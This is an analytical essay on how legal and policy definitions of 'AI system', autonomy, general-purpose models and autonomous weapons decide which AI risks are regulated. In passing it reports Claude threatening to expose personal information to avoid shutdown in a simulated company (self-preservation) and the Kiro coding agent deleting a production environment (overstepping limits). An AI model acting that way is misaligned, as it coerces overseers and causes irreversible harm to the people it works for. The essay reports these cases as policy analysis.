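# How official definitions of autonomy and general-purpose AI decide which risks are regulated

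## What an official definition does, and which documents are compared

Laws and government policies on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to what their definitions cover. Governments have written such definitions since at least 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. The defined terms now include "AI system", "general-purpose AI model", "frontier model" and, in some national strategies, "superintelligence". These terms don't come from a common vocabulary. Drafters wrote each definition to address a particular danger and regulate particular people, so a product can fall under several definitions or none.

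Suppose a company uses one language model in three places, starting with a program that controls drones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) describes a similar real case, a Pentagon competition in which OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones but would have no part in targeting. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cover weapon systems but not unarmed platforms. Whether they cover this program therefore depends on whether the drones it controls carry weapons and how much of the targeting those drones do without an operator. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not apply, because its scope clause, *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national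 security purposes.

When a general-purpose AI model runs a public chatbot in Europe, its maker falls under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count offering a model through a website chatbot as placing it on the market. The company must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is large enough, the company must also evaluate it for serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

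The AI Act's duties mostly do not apply to an unreleased model on a company's private research cluster, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that come before a model reaches the market. However, the European Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market when that use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that decides customers' insurance claims is therefore probably covered, even if it runs on the same cluster.

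### Scope and trigger

A document's scope is the set of things it applies to. A trigger is the feature that brings a particular duty into force for something within that scope. People often confuse the two, especially when they argue about weapons. For example, a gun on a crewed warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches is within the scope of the Pentagon's directive, so the Navy has to test it and its design has to leave room for human judgment. But it does not trigger senior review, the approval that top Pentagon officials must give to some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, because the directive exempts supervised defences like this one. An autonomous weapon for attacking enemy troops would trigger senior review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* likewise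 explained that the 2012 version defined a class of weapons and required review for them unless an exemption applied, but did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop".

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a rule covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it applies. Each of the three placements of the language model falls outside a rule on a different dimension. The AI Act excludes the drone program because of its purpose and the research cluster because of when the work happens. The chatbot company falls outside the Pentagon's directive because of whom the directive binds.

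A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that the objective calls for regulating. The same definition can have both faults. Schuett observes that a law defining AI as systems able to achieve goals in the world would cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. It would also omit a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal.

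### Five ways to draw the line

Drafters can define a regulated class by any of five features, alone or in combination:

- Function, or what the thing does: the Pentagon's directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- Use: San Francisco and Boston restricted facial recognition for law enforcement, whatever software did the recognising.
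- A measured proxy, meaning a quantity that stands in for a risk too hard to measure: the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- The maker or owner: US banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under heightened scrutiny, a precedent that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites for AI.
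- An official's designation: the European Commission can itself name a model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also has five categories, but it includes one for the type of output (text, images and so on) and none for the maker. It also allows for combinations, which is sensible because real definitions often combine categories. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model, for example, combines an amount of training computation (more than 10²³ operations) with a type of output (language, or images or video generated from text).

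The choice of feature affects who has to do the work and how soon a duty begins. A numerical threshold is easy to check but can give the wrong result. A model that only transcribes speech may meet both parts of the Commission's test, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do only one narrow thing. They also include a model that falls below the threshold but is broadly capable. Designation lets officials examine the model itself, but it delays the duties. A provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold has the extra duties from that moment, even while it disputes the classification. If the Commission instead designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the provider has those duties only once the Commission has informed it of the decision.

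### Schuett's yardstick

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, used EU and US law and ordinary good drafting practice to draw up six requirements for a legal definition. He then checked existing definitions of "AI" against them.

| Requirement | What it asks of a definition | Schuett's verdict on definitions of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusiveness | Leave out cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's objective | Not met |
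| No under-inclusiveness | Take in the cases that do need it | Not met by some |
| Precision | Make it possible to say clearly whether a case falls inside | Not met |
| Understandability | Keep to the natural use of words, so that non-experts can apply it | Debatable |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people typically have | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress | Met |

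Schuett concluded that lawmakers should base a regulation's scope on the risk they want to reduce, not on the term "AI". They should define the main causes of that risk by technical approach, application, capability, or preferably a mixture of these. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

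One objection is that courts regularly deal with vague words. Schuett replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving judges to define it would only pass the problem to them. This seems right, but judges, who see one case at a time, might still define the term better. He does not dispute that, and attributes the preference for one approach over the other to legal tradition.

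The six requirements conflict with each other. A broad description of a technique stays usable as technology changes but is less precise, while a numerical threshold is more precise but more likely to become outdated. The first two requirements also can't be judged without knowing the rule's purpose. For example, a definition that leaves out cyber weapons is under-inclusive in a rule against all harmful autonomy but may be sound in a rule about missiles. Schuett calls his verdicts subjective and his list probably incomplete, so the list works better as a set of questions than as a score.

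### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the standard estimate. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the network costs about two operations for every parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. The backward pass, which works out how to correct those numbers, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

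training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A more detailed count that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%. For networks that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only that fraction.

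Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. The two methods usually agree, and Erben and colleagues put the largest gap at about a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. A gap that large hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold, but it could push the estimate for a model just under the threshold over it. The Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%.

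Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can partly check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so it tends to pick out rich companies and spare small ones. But it directly measures the effort put into training, not what a model can do. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold for a general-purpose model. In another, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best proxy available before release, but they would use it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

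### Model, system and agent

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, with its interface, tools and permissions. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, regulations and standards and counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. Many of the model definitions define a model only by its place in a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the network), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

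Who is responsible for a failure depends on where the model ends and the system built on it begins. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because components they had added drew the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind the model, but lifted the ban once OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not affect it. The AI Act tries to cover both models and systems. A company that builds its own general-purpose model into its own product must meet the duties for models as well as any that apply to the system. If it builds on another firm's model, the duties usually split between the two firms.

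An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools with little human input. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent without further training by letting the model run code or send payments. This leaves the model's training compute unchanged, so a compute threshold doesn't capture the difference, even though a mistake can now move money instead of just producing a bad answer. Definitions built around a weapon have a similar problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories would classify agents that process battlefield data and propose courses of action to commanders.

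### The documents and their legal force

| Document | What it is | Whom it binds | Can a court enforce it? | Harm it was written to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2012, reissued 2023) | Internal Pentagon policy | The Department of Defense and its parts | No; the department polices itself | Weapon failures that lead to attacks nobody intended |
| EU AI Act (2024, since amended) | EU regulation | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes | Damage to health, safety and fundamental rights |
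| US export controls | Federal regulations under a statute | Anyone who exports or transfers controlled items | Yes | Foreign military use and the spread of weapons |
| US state frontier-model laws | State statutes, notably in California and New York | Developers of the largest models | Yes | Catastrophic accidents and misuse |
| US federal orders on frontier models | Instructions from the president | Federal agencies; companies only through powers the agencies already hold | Seldom | Threats to national security |
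| National AI strategies | Statements of policy | Nobody | No | Varies, from falling behind rivals to loss of control |

The AI Act is unusual among the documents compared here because it is binding. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* notes that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines set out how it intends to enforce the Act's terms, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret those terms with authority. A company that thinks the Commission has read "placing on the market" too broadly can therefore challenge that reading in court.

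Nobody outside the Pentagon has a comparable way to dispute the meaning of "autonomous weapon system". The department wrote the definition and applies it to its own programs. It can also waive the consequences of meeting that definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the reissued directive for still allowing waivers of senior review, and noted that the text is valid for ten years at most. Two of Schuett's requirements, precision and understandability, come from the principle that people must be able to know what the law demands of them. That principle matters much less for an internal policy, and even less for a strategy that imposes no requirements. A vague term in a directive can still cause problems for the officer who must decide whether a weapon needs review, and for anyone near the target if the officer decides wrongly.

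## "AI system": autonomy as a matter of degree

The AI Act's rules for products apply only to "AI systems". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definition in one long sentence, which the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements.

| Words of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads them | What falls outside |
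|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Runs on computing hardware of any kind, including quantum or biological | Almost nothing |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Has some independence from human involvement | Systems that work only under full manual control |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | May go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that a developer coded, or that people can deduce from its behaviour | Almost nothing |
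| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Uses machine learning, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded | Software that only carries out rules written by people |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Produces one of four broad types of output | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects, or data and other software | Very little |

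Only autonomy and inference could exclude many systems, and autonomy excludes very few. *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as excluding only systems designed to run entirely by hand. Even if a person types in every input, a system qualifies if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Email spam filters and self-driving cars therefore both meet the condition. The guidelines mention a "reasonable" degree of independence at one point but give no scale for measuring it. The Commission also treats the ability to infer as the source of a system's autonomy, so a system that passes the inference test will almost always pass the autonomy test too.

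### The use decides the duties

The European Commission expects the vast majority of products that count as AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, sets transparency rules for some systems, and imposes the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class, neither of which depends on how autonomous the system is. The first covers systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if EU law already requires an outside body to check the product. The second covers systems whose intended use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment,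 essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use. The software remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every recommendation before acting on it. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, choosing stock and setting prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The vending system acts far more independently than the CV sorter, but running a shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In the EU, its provider would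 mainly have to make sure that customers knew they were dealing with an AI.

The list makes sense for the harms that lawmakers had in mind. A biased CV sorter can keep thousands of people out of work even with a person nominally in charge, while a vending machine's losses fall mostly on its owner. Article 6(3) of the Act comes close to a test of degree, because its exemption depends on how much a system influences a decision. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people, including most CV sorters, never qualify. Elsewhere in the Act, autonomy affects how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, and the Commission can consider it when designating a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

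The high-risk duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company with a finished CV sorter therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

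### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 defined AI by the techniques used to build it. An AI system was software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs for "human-defined objectives". The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list as techniques changed. But the third group was so broad that, read literally, it covered much ordinary data analysis. The definition also did not mention autonomy.

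The final wording came mostly from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy democracies. Its 2019 definition described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A separate sentence added that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. In November 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", made inference central and added "content" to the outputs, which brought in programs that write text or make images. EU negotiators, who reached a political deal on the Act a month later, adopted this version almost word for word because they wanted a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations (*Recital 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

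The EU made one structural change to the OECD's text. The OECD observes in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in their autonomy. The EU moved that phrase into the definition itself, and the Commission now treats autonomy as a necessary condition. The result is slightly odd, because the phrase originally described how systems differ, and nearly every candidate system meets the condition.

The US Congress borrowed from the older OECD text when it defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). It kept the phrase "human-defined objectives" but dropped the sentence on autonomy. It added that AI systems use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models automatically, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. The definition creates no duties by itself, but other federal laws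 and policies refer to it.

The older wording is awkward in two places. It omits "content", so a chatbot qualifies only if its text counts as a series of predictions or decisions, which the EU guidelines accept is technically a fair description. The phrase "human-defined objectives" also fits poorly with goals that nobody set. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic told Claude to advance a broad goal, such as American industrial competitiveness, in a simulated company. When Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The EU's "implicit objectives" can include the goal of staying online. The US definition still covers the system, because a person gave it its main goal, but does not describe the goal that the system formed itself.

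### Two borderline programs

Because the autonomy requirement is so easy to meet, most disputes about the EU definition are about the word "infers". The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines exclude databases that sort and filter records, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards that describe figures without recommending anything, and forecasts that only repeat a historical average. They also exclude some uses of machine learning, such as models that speed up an established weather simulation.

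A classical chess program is a harder case. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several turns, then scores each resulting position with a formula written by a programmer. It chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible, a method known as minimax. The program picks its own moves, has an objective and changes the state of a virtual board. The guidelines still exclude it as a "classical heuristic" because it applies predefined rules without learning from data.

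That reason doesn't fit the rest of the document. The European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they also learned nothing from data and instead used rules based on doctors' knowledge. It also lists search methods among the techniques that make something an AI system, and minimax is a search method guided by an expert's knowledge of chess. A chess program poses little risk, but a similar search could assign pupils to schools, and whether it counted as an AI system would decide whether the high-risk duties apply.

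More is at stake with a credit score based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The lender estimates the probability that an applicant will default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments. A computer finds the weights b by fitting the formula to past loans with known outcomes. This is supervised learning, which the guidelines elsewhere treat as a central AI technique. They also count fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, regardless of the method it uses. But a passage on exclusions names logistic regression among the "well established" methods and suggests that long use is a sign of mere "basic data processing". The passage is badly worded and could exclude either logistic regression itself or only systems that help to run it faster.

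Assessing a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. On the broader reading of the exclusion, a bank could avoid the high-risk duties by using a regression instead of a neural network, even though the effect on a rejected applicant would be the same. The narrower reading seems right, because Recital 12 includes approaches that learn from data how to achieve an objective, and older methods such as regression can do this too. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could settle the point. The 2021 proposal would have left little doubt, since its list named both statistical approaches and search methods.

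### Are AI agents covered?

WatersTechnology points out in *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo* that the word "agent" appears in neither the Act nor the accompanying request for technical standards. The European Commission argues in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent is an AI system because it typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has some form of interface. It concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. Smith agrees in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system.

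Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned, however, that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The wording better supports the Commission's view. An agent that deletes a file or sends a payment has made a decision that influences a virtual environment, and the definition sets no upper limit on autonomy.

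The think tank The Future Society also accepts that the Act covers agents, but criticizes what follows from that. Staes-Polet (2025), who co-wrote its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*, presented the draft in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* and called it an "open question" whether agents qualify as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues, who build on the report, conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. The high-risk class is difficult to apply because it depends on the use the provider intended, and the provider of a general agent may not have one particular use in mind.

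The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines partly answer this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that several agents feeding one decision-making system count as a single system, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among them.

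Suppose a company sells an office agent for "any task", and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Under the draft, the agent is high-risk from the start. If the company had clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials, the employer would have changed the intended purpose and would take on the provider's duties. Normally the original provider must then help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, as the Digital Omnibus spells out. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty disappears if the provider clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use, so the employer could end up responsible for a system it cannot examine.

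The case is harder still if the employer gives the agent only a broad instruction, such as "get the new shop staffed", and the agent itself decides to rank applicants. It is unclear whether anyone has changed the intended purpose, because the Act assigns purposes to providers and users, and here the software chose the step that would be high-risk.

Some serious failures involve no listed use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage. Annex III does not list writing software, and a coding agent is not normally a safety component of the infrastructure it edits. Even where the high-risk duties apply, they can be poorly suited to agents. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but there is no single correct answer to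 measure an agent against when it allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Loss of control over a system is instead one of the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess.

There was still little guidance specific to agents in late 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November as one possible subject for future work. The Commission was meanwhile asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response.

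### Schemes in which degree counts

Regulators have used degrees of autonomy before, and cars are the most familiar example. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human driver must watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car needs no human fallback under its set conditions, and at level 5 it is not limited to set conditions. California uses this scale in its rules, requiring a permit to test cars at level 3 or above on public roads.

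The scale depends on what the manufacturer expects of the driver, so the manufacturer has some control over its car's level. Tesla told California's regulator that its city-driving feature was level 2, because the driver had to stay attentive, and therefore needed no such permit. A driver who trusts the car and looks away faces much the same danger whichever level the company chose.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng and co-authors, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent step by step, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant advises while the agent leads. The agent asks an approver only about blockages or consequential actions, and an observer can watch and press an emergency stop. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable model could still run at a low level.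 It also suggests that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The vending-machine agent would rank near the top of this scale, and the CV sorter near the bottom.

Singapore's voluntary 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* asks organisations to consider an agent's autonomy alongside its access to data and tools and whether its actions can be undone. Organisations should then limit the agent's permissions and decide when a person must approve its actions. As Nugteren notes, the framework also recognises that one agent's mistakes can spread to others. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* similarly classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context.

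These mixed schemes are more promising than a rule based on autonomy alone. A fully independent character in a video game needs no regulation, and a company could lower its product's nominal autonomy level by adding an approval button that users press without reading. But a rule that combined independence with the power to take irreversible actions would have covered Kiro, which the EU's list of uses does not. Such a rule would be less precise, because officials can check whether a product screens job applicants much more easily than they can check how closely people supervise it.

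### The military exclusion

Article 2's exclusion for systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes applies to private contractors as well as armies. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers both a simple tool for sorting military supplies and a weapon that finds its own targets.

The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use products. A company might sell a program that detects people in drone footage both to an army, for reconnaissance, and to a border police force. If the army were the only customer, the Act would not apply. Selling to the police as well brings the program within scope, because border control is a civilian purpose, and detecting people for border control is an Annex III use. The company would therefore have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, although the army's own use would stay outside the Act. The army's use would also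 be excluded if it bought the police version off the shelf.

Suppose instead that the company had sold the program only to the army, which then lent it to a civilian rescue service after a flood. According to the Act's preamble, even temporary civilian use brings a military system into scope, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. A border force might try to avoid these rules by calling its patrols national security. The Act does not define that term, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so what counts could vary from country to country until the Court of Justice rules on it.

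## "Autonomous weapon system" in the Pentagon's directive

Autonomy matters much more under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 than under the AI Act, where it decides little. The directive's current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these classes depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple radar-hunting drone from the 1990s can therefore count as autonomous while a newer drone that recognises tanks by itself does not.

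The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which also choose their own targets but are designed to let an operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches is an example of an operator-supervised weapon.

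A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including searching for possible targets, tracking them, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has chosen, timing the shot and steering itself to the target.

The border between the classes therefore depends on "target selection", which means "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, so a model of tank does not qualify. A commander who sends a weapon against the six tanks at a crossroads has selected the targets, but if the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects them.

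### What a weapon can do and what it is for

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. A drone can meet both definitions if its software can pick targets but its manual requires the operator to pick them. Intention then decides whether the drone needs senior review, because the rule exempts a semi-autonomous weapon unless it has a mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously.

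In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) takes this to mean that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. He led the group that drafted the 2012 version. His reading covers a weapon whose manual includes an autonomous setting, but it does not cover one that has the software to operate autonomously if its planners never made such a setting part of its intended use. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy.

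Relying on intention is defensible. Almost any homing missile could find its own target if someone fired it carelessly, so a rule based on capability alone would cover much of the existing arsenal. The directive also makes the stated intention binding inside the department. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. Procurement rules must require officials to document each claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, adds that modifying a weapon to give it autonomous functions brings it under review, however long it has been in service.

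These safeguards work only if forces use the weapon in combat as planned, and a commander who is losing drones to jamming has a strong reason to use every function the drones have. The Turkish company STM says that an operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but STM disputes this.

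### Senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed weapon needs senior review. It consists of four questions:

1. Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, and does it defend crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle)?
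3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, and does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to equipment?

A weapon goes through ordinary procurement if the answer to any of the four questions is yes. Otherwise, three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

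Before development, these officials verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no fixed measure. They also check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that the plan accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests, a finished legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

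The first review comes fairly late in a weapon's life. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. Developers can therefore do laboratory work, build early prototypes and run field experiments before any senior official has to approve the weapon. The term "fielding" also excludes tests and exercises, but it includes prototypes put into operational use.

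The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases used to require the weapon to be on the ship or at the base. Since 2023 it has also covered weapons elsewhere on a network. Scharre points out that people on the spot could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, which a distant supervisor cannot do. Breaking Defense interprets the new rule as letting the weapon keep firing even if the network fails and its supervisor can no longer see or command it. That is doubtful, because an operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can stop it even when it fails, and the directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that nobody can stop once the link is down may not count as operator-supervised.

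The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser because it is not limited to stopping time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in enemy territory "almost any weapon could be construed as 'defending' the platform". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies is given an autonomous cannon to defend itself, without senior approval, then wanders near a tank formation and fights it. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, though tanks usually have people inside.

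A weapon that meets none of the exemptions can still skip the review with a waiver. Any of the four reviewing officials may request one from the Deputy Secretary of Defense in a case of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver.

Outsiders do not know how often the department has used the review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, but at a briefing in January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Breaking Defense inferred from the 2019 statement that either no program had the features that trigger review or the department had waived it. According to Kahn, some leaders in the department saw the review as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. This suggests another explanation, that program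 managers kept operators in charge of targeting to avoid review. If they did, the definition influenced the design of weapons without any review taking place.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

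Some of these exclusions are harmless, since an unguided shell, for example, does not select targets. But mines fit the definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well, because an armed mine attacks whatever sets it off without an operator intervening. Without the exclusion, senior officials would have to approve any new type of mine twice.

The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities leaves a larger gap. A program that spread through an enemy's power grid and chose which controllers to disable could select far more targets than a drone, yet the directive would not apply to it. The armed forces would need other rules on who must approve such a program and how far it may spread.

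A surveillance drone that finds and follows vehicles by itself stays outside the directive until someone arms it. Early armed drones reportedly escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. Human Rights Watch accepts that the 2023 rules on modified weapons could address that criticism. The definition of "weapon system" comes from the department's general dictionary of military terms, and it is unclear whether it covers software that only proposes targets. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

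### Five test cases

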